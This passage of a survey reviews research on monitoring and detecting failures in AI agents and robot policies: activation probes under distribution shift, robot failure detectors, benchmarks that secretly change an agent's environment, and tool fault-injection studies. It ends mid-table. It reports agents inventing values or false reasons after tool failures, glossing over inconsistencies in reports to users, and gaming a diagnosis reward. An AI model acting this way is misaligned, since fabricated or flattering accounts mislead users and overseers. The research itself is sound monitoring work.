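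Ordinary probes did badly in both studies. On the price task, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.63 when the currency changed. A method that uses only activations shown to affect the answer held up. This requirement excludes activations that only reflect the prompt's format, because transplanting them would not change the answer as predicted. Dubanowska and colleagues also tested a larger change, moving the detectors to another dataset, whereas Huang and colleagues kept the task and its solution the same. And "hallucination" covers many kinds of error that may share no mechanism, so there may be no single set of activations to find.

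*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) compared both approaches in one setting. Two models wrote programs and then judged with a single "yes" or "no" whether each was correct. The detectors predicted whether that judgment was right. One test changed the programming language, and another moved the detectors from competition puzzles to practical tasks that call software libraries. The table gives AUROCs from these experiments.

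| What changed | Ordinary probe, before and after | Counterfactual simulation, before and after | Model's output probability, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues: currency sign | 0.96, 0.63 | 0.91, 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Campos and colleagues: programming language, Qwen3-Coder | 0.76, 0.67 | 0.76, 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Campos and colleagues: programming language, gpt-oss | 0.77, 0.67 | 0.81, 0.69 | 0.54 |
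| Campos and colleagues: puzzles to practical tasks, Qwen3-Coder | 0.70, 0.48 | 0.69, 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Dubanowska and colleagues: RAGTruth to SQuAD | 0.80, 0.51 | not tested | not tested |

The causal approach helped only when the programming language changed but the problems stayed the same, and the benefit was clear for only one of the two models. When the kind of task changed, both it and the ordinary probe failed. An agent's monitor might therefore handle a renamed file or a new output format but not a new kind of work. Designers would also have to find the relevant mechanism first, which is hard for open-ended tasks.

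Even where the causal approach helped, it mostly identified problems on which the model's judgments were unreliable in general. Among programs written for the same problem, the trained detectors' AUROC for Qwen3-Coder was only about 0.62 after the language changed. Hathidara's agents had the same weakness, in that their confidence ranked tasks much better than it ranked attempts at the same task.

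### Detecting failure in robots

A vision-language-action model controls a robot directly, turning camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) built a failure detector for such models. At each step, a small network reads the activations from the model's last layer. In one version, the network gives each step a value between 0 and 1, and the running total is the failure score. The researchers trained the network on successful and failed runs of several tasks, then tested it on tasks that were not in the training data.

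SAFE raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold that varies over time,

δ(t) = μ(t) + h(t),

where μ(t) is the average score of successful runs at step t and h(t) is a safety margin. A method called conformal prediction sets the margin from a separate set of successful runs. The designer chooses a number α, and a new successful run then has a probability of at most α of triggering an alarm at any point. At α = 0.1, no more than one successful run in ten should cause a false alarm. The guarantee requires the new run to be exchangeable with the runs that set the threshold, and a change in the robot's surroundings can break that condition. It also puts no limit on the number of missed failures.

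In simulation, this version of SAFE had an average AUROC of 0.81 on familiar tasks and 0.78 on new ones. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance fell from 0.80 to 0.67, although it also used examples of both success and failure. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, found a similar drop for one robot policy. The balanced accuracy of Mahalanobis distance (the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged) fell from 0.67 on familiar tasks to 0.51 on new ones, about the level of guessing. A new task probably moves the activations away from those seen on familiar tasks whether or not the robot succeeds.

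Park and colleagues also criticise SAFE's training for treating every step of a failed run as a failure. If a robot picks up a carrot correctly but misses the bowl, even the successful grasp is treated as a failure. Their own method requires only that the highest failure score in a failed run exceed the highest in a successful one. It also encourages a jump in the score within each failed run. Its alarms came close to when human annotators judged that the failure began, which matters if someone is to intervene.

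*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) presents a failure detector that needs no failure data. Because a robot can succeed in an unfamiliar scene and fail in one that looks ordinary, the detector combines two signals. The first is the Mahalanobis distance between the last layer's activations and those produced by the training data, measured separately for each token. The second is how much the robot's successive plans differ. The model plans several movements ahead, carries out the first few and plans again, so consecutive plans overlap. If they repeatedly differ where they overlap, the robot is probably having trouble with the task.

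On physical robots, neither signal was always better. When the policy π0.5 stacked blocks, comparing plans scored 0.95 and distance scored 0.73 on the area under the precision–recall curve, a measure similar to average precision. When a different policy, X-VLA, did a drawer task, comparing plans scored 0.83 and distance scored 0.90. An alarm triggered by either signal scored 0.81 on block stacking and 0.91 on the drawer task. Combining the signals is useful mainly because nobody knows in advance which kind of failure will occur.

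### Preparing the detector for change

Another remedy is to include some changed conditions in the data used to build the detector. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) collect extra runs with added objects, cluttered backgrounds or reworded instructions, and use them to train a SAFE-style probe and set its threshold. They then test the probe under shifts such as new objects, different lighting and altered starting positions.

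For the full method, the table shows an area measure and F1, which combines precision P and hit rate R as 2PR / (P + R).

| Robot policy | F1, always predicting failure | F1, SAFE | F1, SAFECAST | Area, SAFE | Area, SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| π0, physical robot | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
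| π0-FAST, physical robot | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

The ROC-AUC that Rajaprakash and colleagues report isn't an ordinary AUROC. They calculate hit and false-alarm rates at nine values of α, from 0.1 to 0.9, and take the area under only the part of the curve that these points cover, whereas an ordinary AUROC covers every false-alarm rate from 0 to 1. If a detector catches every failure and its false-alarm rate rises from 10% to 50% over the nine settings, its area is 0.4, although its ordinary AUROC would be at least 0.9. Always predicting failure gives a single point, so the area is zero, while the ordinary AUROC would be 0.5. SAFECAST's 0.38 on the physical π0 robot therefore doesn't mean that it ranked runs worse than chance. Its lead over SAFE also doesn't prove that it ranked them better, because a wider range of false-alarm rates increases the area too.

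The F1 scores for that robot are a more serious problem. SAFE scored 0.41 and SAFECAST scored 0.54, both below the 0.73 for a rule that always predicts failure. That rule scores well because the robot failed often, in about 58% of the test runs if we work backward from its F1 score and perfect hit rate. The rule would be useless in practice because it would stop every run, but F1 doesn't count successful runs that are correctly left alone. The detectors' scores are also averages over all nine settings, including strict ones that probably miss many failures. Even so, these scores provide no evidence that either detector was useful on this robot. The data were also scarce, with only 14 successes in the original threshold runs for this policy and nine more in the extra runs.

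On the other three policies, SAFECAST beat both SAFE and the rule, though in two cases it beat the rule by only 0.04. Its benefit depends on designers anticipating the kinds of change the robot will meet, and Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that performance may still drop under changes unlike the ones they collected. The extra runs also don't restore the conformal guarantee.

### Whether the model uses the signal

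In two of the simulated runs that Gu and colleagues show, the robot misses its grasp and goes on to the placing movement with nothing in its gripper. SAFE's score passes the threshold, so the activations contained information about the failure that the robot didn't act on.

*Legible Failures* (2026) shows more directly that a language model's activations can contain information the model doesn't use. Models had to track which obligation belonged to which entity in a text full of distractions. A probe read the answer from the activations. If it differed from the model's own answer, the researchers pushed the activations towards the probe's reading, without consulting the correct answer. This raised accuracy on all eight models tested, so the activations had often contained a better answer than the one the model gave. On six models, the probe also detected errors better than the model's own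 confidence did when the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of interference changed. This advantage disappeared on one model when two of these changed at once.

The activations that control a model's decision can also carry little information about whether that decision is correct. Campos and colleagues transplanted a small part of the activations in some layers of gpt-oss, which made the model adopt another program's verdict more than 90% of the time. That same part predicted whether a verdict was correct with an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.58, where 0.5 is chance.

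Some errors may leave no signal in a model's activations. *D-Score* (Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes false statements that conflict with something the model represents internally from those for which the model has no information that contradicts them. A better probe won't help detect the second kind.

A model may be unable to report a signal that a probe finds. SAFE's robots, for example, output only movements, so they can't report a failed grasp.

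## Experiments in which the environment changes without notice

A language-model agent writes down much of what it is doing, so researchers can test directly whether it notices that its world model no longer fits its environment. They change something in the environment without telling the agent, then look at what it writes and does next. The change has to affect something the agent relies on, since removing a program it would never have run gives it nothing to notice.

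### Breaking an assumption behind a successful run

Singh and colleagues start from successful runs to find suitable changes to the environment. Their pipeline, AGNI (assumption-guided novelty injection), first has GPT-5.5 attempt a terminal task eight times, and drops the task if every attempt fails. GPT-5.5 then reads the attempts and lists the assumptions they depended on, with evidence for each and a note on what an agent would need to notice if the assumption were false. Finally, it proposes changes that would break one of these assumptions and writes the code for them.

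One task is to start a server in the background and register a machine-learning model on it. In the original environment, GPT-5.5 launched the server with nohup, a standard command for keeping programs running in the background. AGNI added a script with the same name where the system looks first, and this script does not launch the server. The task remains solvable because the original command is still on the machine and the server also starts without nohup.

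A changed task qualifies only if the original reference solution fails, a rewritten one succeeds, and GPT-5.5 solves the task in at least one of eight new attempts. Every successful attempt must also show an adaptation to the change. The agent's instructions and the standard for success stay the same. Singh and colleagues selected 345 pairs of original and changed tasks from three collections, and seven models attempted each version five times. The table shows the results for the main set of 140 pairs.

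| Model | Success, original tasks | Success, changed tasks | Changed runs that repeated a failed approach | Changed runs that ended right after a failed or partial step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 9.8% | 14% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.1% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 17.4% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 15.2% | 20% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 40.7% | 16% |
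| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 27.8% | 21% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 28.1% | 31% |
| Mean | 84.1% | 53.4% | | |

Mean success fell by 30.7 points on the main set, and by 26.0 and 16.5 points on the other two. A model's success on the original tasks only partly predicted its success on the changed ones. GPT-5.4-mini did slightly better than Kimi-2.6 on the original tasks but 13 points worse on the changed ones. The three weakest models on the changed tasks took less than one additional turn on average, while the three strongest took between 1.4 and 2.2.

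### Recognising a change and acting on it

GPT-5.5 then labelled each step of the runs in changed environments, marking where the agent recognised the change, diagnosed it or revised its strategy.

By these labels, GPT-5.5 recognised the change in 80.6% of its runs, diagnosed it in 78.5% and successfully revised its strategy in 77.5%. Grok-4.20 recognised the change almost as often, in 80.0% of runs, but diagnosed it in only 55.3% and revised its strategy in 47.1%. Singh and colleagues conclude that recognition alone doesn't explain why some models adapt better than others. Recognition still seems to have been the main obstacle for GPT-5.5, which failed 25.5% of its runs and didn't recognise the change in 19.4%. Its drop from recognition to revision was only 3 percentage points, compared with 33 for Grok-4.20.

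In some of the unrecognised cases, the agent never produced the evidence it needed to notice the change. In a task to build a login service, AGNI had added a setting that overrode the service's database configuration. The service could be built without errors but crashed when launched. In one run, GPT-5.5 checked that the finished file existed and stopped. In another, it launched the service, read the error, found the setting and fixed the problem.

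In other runs, the agent noticed the problem but still failed. Kimi-2.6 had to restore an updated biography to a website using Git, a program that tracks versions of files. AGNI had configured Git to resolve the conflict between the two versions by reusing an earlier decision, which kept the old text. In one run, Kimi-2.6 read the file and recognised the old biography, but saved it anyway because Git listed the conflict as resolved.

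Singh and colleagues also ran a version in which the instructions stated exactly what had changed but not how to deal with it. Agents given these instructions recovered 71.7% of the lost success on average, with individual models ranging from 59.2% to 82.1%. The remaining loss suggests that some changes make a task harder even for an agent that knows about them. The instructions told agents both that something had changed and what it was before they started work, so the experiment can't show how much each piece of information helped. Agents also avoided spending steps on an approach that no longer worked.

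### How GPT-5.5's several roles affect the results

GPT-5.5 proposed the changes, decided which tasks were solvable and judged the runs. The solvability check excluded any change that GPT-5.5 failed to recover from in all eight attempts, including changes it never noticed. The task-building instructions also required each change to show up in something the agent could see, such as an error or a command's output. Both choices probably make the recognition rates higher than they would be for changes in general.

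The 30.7-point drop in success also depends on how Singh and colleagues selected the tasks. The instructions called for changes that would trip up a weaker or less careful agent, and they balanced the final sets by difficulty. The drop therefore isn't an estimate of how much a typical change in ordinary use would lower success. GPT-5.5 rated 72% of the changes as clearly realistic, but it was again judging its own work.

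The tasks seem relevant to the other models, since agents used the changed part of the environment in 90.7% to 99.0% of runs, depending on the model and task set. It is harder to say whether the design favours GPT-5.5. The changes target assumptions from its own runs, which should put it at a disadvantage, but the filter keeps only changes it can handle.

GPT-5.5 ran at high reasoning effort and Grok-4.20 ran with reasoning turned off, which may explain the gap between them in diagnosis and revision. The judge also knew what had changed and whether the run had passed, so it may have read ordinary remarks as recognition. Singh and colleagues report no comparison of its judgments with human labels.

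Singh and colleagues also give no false-alarm rate, because they labelled only the runs in changed environments, although each model had also attempted the original tasks. Surprises such as a mistyped path or a slow download occur in terminal work even when the environment hasn't changed, and an agent that often blamed the environment for them would still score well on recognition. A judge could measure the false-alarm rate by labelling both sets of runs without knowing which ones contain a change.

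### A hidden rule that changes

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested a kind of change that produces no error, whereas a blocked command usually produces one at once. In one of its 256 episodes, the agent plays a production planner who chooses one of four actions for each work order in a series, from leaving the schedule alone to moving the work elsewhere. Eight numbers describe each order, including the hours of labour it still needs and whether the production line is speeding up or slowing down. A hidden rule uses only three of these numbers to determine the reward for each action.

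An episode has 12 batches of eight cases. Before each batch, the agent can test up to 16 cases it makes up and see what each of the four actions would earn. After each batch, it learns what its choices earned. After the fifth, sixth or seventh batch, the rule changes. A different number replaces one of the three that mattered, and the effect of another of the three is reversed. For the production planner, the expected repair time stops mattering and the forecast downtime starts to matter. A rising production rate, which used to favour milder action, now favours stronger action. The researchers chose the cases after the change so that the old and new rules have different best actions in about half of them.

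The agents' instructions said that the rule might change, but only between batches, and that a sharp fall in earnings could be a sign that it had. The agents didn't know whether or when a change would come.

The six models that had learned the rule well enough to clearly beat guessing scored an average of 26.9 points lower in the first batch after the change. Over the last two batches, all six were still 6.9 to 19.2 points below their earlier level.

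### Scoring the agent's account of the change

Just before the change and again at the end, each agent had to name the numbers that mattered and the direction of each one's effect. Wang and colleagues score the differences between the two answers against the three actual changes: one number stopped mattering, another started to matter, and a third reversed its effect. The score is F1, which combines precision and recall.

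With the production planner, GPT-6 Sol correctly replaced the repair time with the forecast downtime but still reported the old effect for the production rate. It made this error even though it had tested two cases that differed only in the production rate, and stronger action was more beneficial at the higher rate. Both differences it reported were correct, so its precision was 1, but it found only two of the three true differences, so its hit rate was 2/3 and its F1 was 0.8.

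The table gives the averages. In the second column, 0 is the score for random choices and 100 is the score for always choosing the best action.

| Model | Score on the cases | F1 for describing the change | Same account before and after | Old test cases repeated after the change, per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 67.3 | 63.7% | 12.1% | 10.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9 | 47.6% | 21.9% | 7.0 |
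| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.9 | 44.5% | 29.4% | 16.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7 | 25.9% | 54.2% | 5.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1 | 10.0% | 65.6% | 0.7 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 20.6 | 10.3% | 44.3% | 0.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3 | 13.8% | 29.6% | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 6.3% | 33.3% | 0.2 |

Wang and colleagues call the F1 score "Change Recognition", but it measures how well an agent diagnoses the change. An agent scores zero if it concludes from a run of bad results that the rule has changed but never works out how. AGNI would count that agent as having recognised the change. GPT-6 Sol's score of 47.6% therefore doesn't mean that it notices changes less often than GPT-5.5, which scored 80.6%. AGNI's diagnosis rate is more comparable to the F1 score, but AGNI gives no partial credit and its agents have a visible fault to investigate.

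Across all models, agents gave the same account before and after the change in 36.3% of eligible episodes. Many of these agents probably missed the change, though some may have suspected one without being able to describe it. A different account doesn't prove that an agent noticed the change either. Llama-3.1-8B changed its account in two thirds of episodes, but its new accounts were almost always wrong, which suggests that it was guessing both times. Wang and colleagues collected only one account in episodes without a change, so their results don't show the false-alarm rate, which is how often agents revise their account when the rule has stayed the same.

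Agents reported 33.5% of the numbers that had started or stopped mattering, but only 10.8% of the effects that had reversed. Part of this difference comes from the scoring, which counts a reversal only if the agent had the direction right both before and after the change.

### Why a changed rule is harder to notice

When the planted script blocks nohup, the agent sees "Operation not permitted", a message that would be very unlikely if nothing had changed, so one observation is enough to recognize the change. In *AdaExploreBench*, the agent's earnings get worse on average, but any single bad result could also come from an ordinary mistake.

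The better an agent has learned the old rule, the sooner it can detect a change. Suppose an agent picks the best action 80% of the time, and then the best action changes in half of the cases. If its mistakes were spread evenly over the other actions, its accuracy falls to about 43%. Lorden's formula implies that a detector would need about 21 cases, or nearly three batches, to notice this drop if it uses only whether each choice was right and allows one false alarm per 1,000 cases. An agent that was right only 50% of the time would fall to 33%, and the detector would need about 122 cases. Only 40 to 56 cases remain after the change, so the weaker agent can't expect to detect it from its results alone.

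An agent can get much stronger evidence by repeating an old test case. The payoffs have no random component, so if the same case now gives a different payoff, the rule has changed. The three models with the highest F1 scores repeated between 7 and 16 old cases per episode, while four of the other five repeated about one or fewer. For the models that could describe changes at all, episodes with more repeats tended to have higher F1 scores. Repeating cases may have revealed the change, or agents may have repeated cases because they already suspected a change.

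Wang and colleagues tested this partly by forcing agents to try some cases before every batch, without telling them which ones. Across seven models, the average number of distinct test cases rose from 43 to 63 per episode. Scores on the cases didn't improve, but F1 rose for five of the seven models, most for Qwen3.8-27B (from 25.9% to 38.7%).

In another version, agents could look back at all their earlier cases, choices and results. Scores rose by 10.3 points on average, but the agents became no better at describing the change. Qwen3.8-27B's score instead fell by 3.9 points, and its F1 fell from 25.9% to 13.9%. The model almost stopped repeating old cases, and Wang and colleagues suggest that it relied on records from before the change.

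AGNI also includes changes that produce no error, such as the log files with a different text encoding. Singh and colleagues don't report recognition rates for these changes separately, so we can't tell from their data how much of the 80% depends on error messages.

### Continuing with an outdated plan

In *STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the environment changes partway through a task, often invalidating steps the agent has already taken. The 227 tasks involve bookings, deliveries and similar work with software tools. In one example, the agent has to get insulin to a clinic, and an emergency order shortens the clinic's opening hours after the van has left. The agent finds out only if it looks up the hours again. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 35.4% of the tasks. Hui and colleagues also tested four models on versions without the changes, and all four did better on those.

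Hui and colleagues compared successful and failed runs and found that agents often carried on with the plan they had made before the change. These agents called the same tools again with similar inputs without first checking the current state. In one run, an agent kept trying a route that had become blocked. Other agents saw that something had failed but misread the cause, for example by treating a new regulation as a technical fault. Others changed their plan without checking whether the new one met the user's needs. For instance, one agent moved supplies from elsewhere but never checked whether there were enough.

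Thirty of the tasks become impossible after the change, and an agent passes only if it recognises this and tells the user. These tasks test recognition and reporting more directly than the others. The five closed models passed between 52% and 59% of them, DeepSeek-V3.2 passed 63%, and GPT-5.4-mini passed 7%, though small differences mean little with only 30 tasks. Hui and colleagues score the solvable tasks by their final state, so the scores don't show how often a model wrongly tells the user that a solvable task can't be done.

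*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) uses a puzzle in which the agent explores a grid, collects three keys and leaves through a door. The agent sees only the squares around it, sometimes incorrectly. Every 25 steps, a change in the "weather" can alter how reliably it moves and how much energy it uses. At step 100, the agent's abilities change, so its moves may fail more often. Four of the five models escaped in 22% to 50% of episodes, depending on the model and the size of the grid. The fifth, a version of Qwen3 without extended reasoning, escaped once in 150 episodes.

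These success rates are weak evidence of whether the agents noticed changes, because all the difficulties were present at once and the agent's log could include entries such as "ENV SHIFT". The change at step 100 may also have had little effect on the successful runs, which averaged between 23 and 85 steps for the four better models. The agents' choice of actions is more informative. They could use energy to see further or to reveal hidden squares, and the four better models did so mainly in the first few steps. After that they mostly moved, even though conditions kept shifting.

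### More reasoning

More reasoning before each action helped some models cope with AGNI's changes. When Singh and colleagues raised GPT-5.4-mini from low to high reasoning effort, its success on changed tasks rose from 41.5% to 61.9%. Its success on the original tasks rose less, so the gap between the two rates shrank from 44.0 to 32.6 percentage points. GPT-OSS-120B's success on changed tasks rose from 22.2% to 35.3%, but its gap shrank only from 52.8 to 48.9 points. Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort, with 74.7%, and fell to 70.8% at high effort.

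In *STT-Arena*, turning on reasoning clearly improved the results of a Claude, a DeepSeek and a GLM model but made almost no difference to a Qwen model. Neither study reports recognition rates at different levels of effort, so it is unclear whether more reasoning helps agents notice changes or only helps them work out a response.

### Training on changed environments

Ordinary training makes an agent better at its tasks without making it much more adaptable. Singh and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on terminal tasks using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The table shows its success on the main set after different kinds of training. None of the test tasks appeared in training.

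| Training | Success, original tasks | Success, changed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% |
| Original tasks only | 56.9% | 11.1% |
| Original tasks only, also learning to predict the terminal's output | 68.7% | 26.3% |
| Original tasks and changed versions of other tasks | 56.2% | 27.6% |
| Original and changed versions of the same tasks | 59.8% | 29.5% |
| The same pairs, with a label for the purpose of each action | 64.3% | 37.9% |

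Replacing half of the original training tasks with changed ones raised success on changed tasks from 11.1% to between 27.6% and 29.5%, without meaningfully lowering success on the original ones. The gain was much smaller on a harder set of tasks, where success on changed tasks rose from 2.7% to at most 5.0%. AGNI produced the changes for both training and testing, so they are probably more like each other than like the changes an agent would meet in use.

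ECHO also trains the model to predict the terminal's output, which most language-model agents never do explicitly. It improved success on changed tasks almost as much as training on changed environments did. But it also improved success on the original tasks, and the gap between the two was 42.4 points, only slightly smaller than the 45.8 points after ordinary training. Singh and colleagues don't report whether the trained model compares its predictions with the actual output.

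In the last row of the table, the agent has to label each command as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. Adding these labels to the instructions of an already trained model raised success on changed tasks from 29.5% to 32.6%, and training with them from the start raised it to 37.9%. For the model trained with labels, Singh and colleagues counted actions such as checking the finished work but didn't measure how often it recognised a change, so the gains don't show that it recognises more changes. The gains could also come from habits that work whether or not an assumption holds, such as reading a file before processing it.

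Hui and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on successful runs that they had edited to remove blind repetition and to make the agent check the current state after a change and verify the result at the end. With further reinforcement learning, the model's success on *STT-Arena* rose from 10.6% to 27.2%, compared with 31% to 35% for the closed models. On the impossible tasks it rose from 10% to 64%. Success on solvable tasks rose as well, so the model hadn't simply learned to declare every task impossible. Before the reinforcement learning, the editing added only about 2 points to overall success, but it cut tool calls from 32.7 to 15.3 per task.

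Rewarding an agent for appearing to diagnose problems can make it perform worse. Singh and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B a small bonus for trying new fixes after it had responded to a failed command with an action labelled as diagnosis or revision. The share of failures followed by an action with one of these labels within two commands rose from 31.5% to 88.2%. But the share of commands that failed also rose, from 17.0% to 41.2%, and success on changed tasks fell from 37.9% to 25.1%.

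## Experiments in which tool results, guidance or memories are wrong

A language-model agent learns about its surroundings from the results its tools return, the guidance people give it and the notes it has stored from earlier work. Researchers can make any of these wrong and leave everything else unchanged. For tools, they use fault injection, in which software placed between the agent and its tools passes most calls through unchanged but replaces a result with an error message or false data at a chosen point. Since the researchers know the true result, they know what the agent had to notice.

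*Tools Fail* (2024) pointed out that most work on tool use assumed that errors come with explicit signals. It tested models with a calculator that silently gave false outputs, which the models often accepted. The experiment used single outputs, whereas an agent has to notice a bad result in the middle of other work.

### Error messages and plausible wrong values

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how much the error message itself matters. Six models worked through 24 multi-step tasks in simulated systems for jobs such as booking travel, trading shares and managing files. The Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families each supplied two models, an ordinary one and one that reasons at length before it acts.

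In each faulted trial, a single fault occurred, and later calls worked normally. Three of the four kinds of fault produced an error message: the call timed out, the tool had disappeared, or a parameter had a new name. The fourth returned a wrong value in the right format, such as a number that was off by 20% to 60% or a list with one item missing. A judge model that didn't know whether there had been a fault then read the call, the result and the agent's next words, and decided whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Kraishan excluded 226 of the 1,920 trials because the fault never occurred in them.

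| What happened to the call | Agent treated the result as a problem | Run ended in the same state as a fault-free run |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% |
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% |

Agents flagged 91.3% of the faults that came with an error message, and the rate was almost identical for all three types, even though they call for different responses. Agents flagged only 58.8% of the wrong values, though this figure is uncertain because there were just 24 tasks (95% confidence interval 46% to 71%). To catch a wrong value, an agent has to compare it with something else it knows, such as the fact that a fuel level can't exceed the size of the tank. When agents didn't flag a wrong value, they sometimes explained the inconsistency away in their report to the user.

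Wrong values may do more harm than the last column suggests, because it records only the final state of the simulated system. If the agent reads a wrong number and passes it on to the user, that state doesn't change, so the column misses the error. Even without faults, two runs of the same model and task match only 63.3% of the time.

### False alarms

Kraishan also measured how often agents report a problem when no fault was injected, which the experiments with secretly changed environments did not do. The rate was 26.8%, so an agent's report of a problem is weak evidence of a silent fault. Treated as a yes-or-no score, with ties counted as half, the report has an AUROC of (1 + 0.588 − 0.268) / 2 = 0.66.

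Silent faults are presumably much rarer in real use than in the experiment. Suppose 1 result in 100 is silently wrong. Out of 10,000 results, agents would flag 59 of the 100 wrong ones and about 2,650 of the 9,900 correct ones, so only about 2% of the flagged results would be wrong.

The true false-alarm rate is probably below 26.8%, because the simulated systems also produce genuine errors, such as failed logins and insufficient balances. Kraishan excluded the fault-free trials in which the judged call itself returned such an error (agents correctly flagged 90% of those), but some of the remaining alarms may concern genuine problems elsewhere in the run. Even if half of them did, only about 4% of alarms in the example would point to a silent fault.

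### Reasoning models and reminders to check

The reasoning models flagged faults less often than their non-reasoning counterparts, by 9.3 percentage points on average, but changed their next action more often, by 10.4 points. The two groups reached the expected final state about equally often. The difference in flagging was clearest for Qwen, and three pairs of models are too few to generalize from. The judge relied on what agents wrote, so an agent that noticed a problem but didn't mention it was counted as having missed it.

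Kraishan then told the two Claude models to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected. This made no measurable difference. The models flagged 60.6% of the wrong values without the instruction and 59.6% with it.

Noticing a fault was only loosely connected with recovering from it. Among trials with the same fault, agents that noticed it recovered more often, but part of that advantage came from differences between models. The advantage doesn't show up in the overall rates, where agents recovered in 55.6% of the trials in which they flagged the result and 55.7% of those in which they didn't, because wrong values were both the hardest fault to notice and one of the easiest to recover from by this measure.

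### Inventing an answer after a tool fails

An agent that doesn't recognise a failed call may invent the information it was supposed to retrieve. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) required Gemini 2.5 Flash to look up a value, such as an account balance, with a tool that never returned anything usable. The tool returned either an error status or an "ok" status with the value missing, outdated, unreadable or replaced by "[REDACTED]".

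Under an ordinary business-style prompt, 14.1% of responses were dishonest by the researchers' definition. Almost all of these gave a value the tool had not supplied, or repeated the unreadable text as though it were the answer. The rest declined to answer but gave a false reason, such as a privacy policy that didn't exist. When the tool reported an error, none of the responses were dishonest. When it reported success, the rate ranged from 3.5% when its output was cut off to 45.3% when the value was redacted. "[REDACTED]" is clearly not a bank balance, so the model was relying on the reported status and paying too little attention to the content.

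One added instruction reduced the dishonest share from 14.1% to 0.87%. It told the model to begin its answer with a line stating whether the retrieval was OK or had FAILED, and listed the kinds of result that count as failures. Telling the model to verify the result, without giving it an alternative to answering, reduced the share only to 6.5%. However, every result in this benchmark was unusable, so the experiment doesn't show how often the first instruction would make a model declare failure when the data are fine.

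*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four agents with faults that are harder to see. The agents worked with real files, databases and a local web server, and in some runs a query returned only part of its data. One agent added up half the rows in a sales table and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the correct figure was $48,750.

Agents stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 17.3% of 2,100 runs, which covered nine kinds of fault. Across models, the rate ranged from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. Across kinds of fault, it reached 38.3% when the data were incomplete. When the system denied permission to read a file, agents admitted failure in 78.1% of runs and invented answers in 15.3%. These rates slightly understate the effect of the faults, because some faults never occurred or changed nothing.

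Kaynar and colleagues found that agents invented answers in 7.0% of runs in which they repeated a visibly failing call three or more times, compared with 20.7% of runs in which they repeated it at most once. The researchers had expected that agents might invent answers after many failed attempts. When data were incomplete or malformed, agents rarely repeated the call, and instead accepted the data the first time they saw them and built on them.

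To check that the returned content was responsible, Kaynar and colleagues varied only that content and kept the tool and the timing of the fault the same. The table lists this experiment alongside the other two.

| Experiment | Measure | Tool reports a failure | Only the content is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | Agent treats the result as a problem | 91.3% | 58.8% |
| Sethi and colleagues | Dishonest response | 0.0% | 3.5–45.3% |
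| Kaynar and colleagues | Wrong answer stated as fact | 16.0% | 35.2% |

The tasks, models and measures differ, but in all three experiments agents handled a failure much better when the tool announced it.

An instruction seems to help most when the model can see that the data are bad. Kaynar and colleagues told their agents to report unavailable data and never invent a value. The share of invented answers fell from 15% to 6% when permission was denied, but went from 38% to 40% when the data were incomplete. An agent that hasn't noticed the missing rows has no reason to apply the instruction. Kraishan's reminder to check may have the same limitation.

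Reasoning did help in this study. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped the same agents from writing out their reasoning, the share of invented answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. Kraishan compared separately trained models and counted only what they wrote about the result, so the two findings don't directly conflict. Written reasoning may give an agent a chance to reject bad data, but training a model to reason for longer doesn't necessarily make it better at doing so.

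### Agents that know a result is suspect

Agents also give wrong answers after someone tells them that a result has failed a test. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent slightly wrong requests to 15 public research APIs, the interfaces through which programs request data from online services. Eleven of the APIs answered at least one such request without reporting an error. For example, if a request misnames the filter that should restrict a search to human data, some services ignore the filter and count everything, and one count was 691 times too large.

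In their main experiment, agents had to count the records in a catalogue that met two or three conditions. Some requests silently returned a wrong count, and repeating them gave the same number. An agent can't tell from a single count that it is wrong, but extra queries can expose the error. Suppose a catalogue has 120 blood samples. The number collected in 2024 plus the number not collected in 2024 should be 120. If the service ignores the year, it returns 120 for both, and the total is 240. The researchers' software ran such checks automatically and used different methods to handle results that failed them.

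| What happened after a failed check | Seven open models | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 89.4% | 62.3% | 59.0% |
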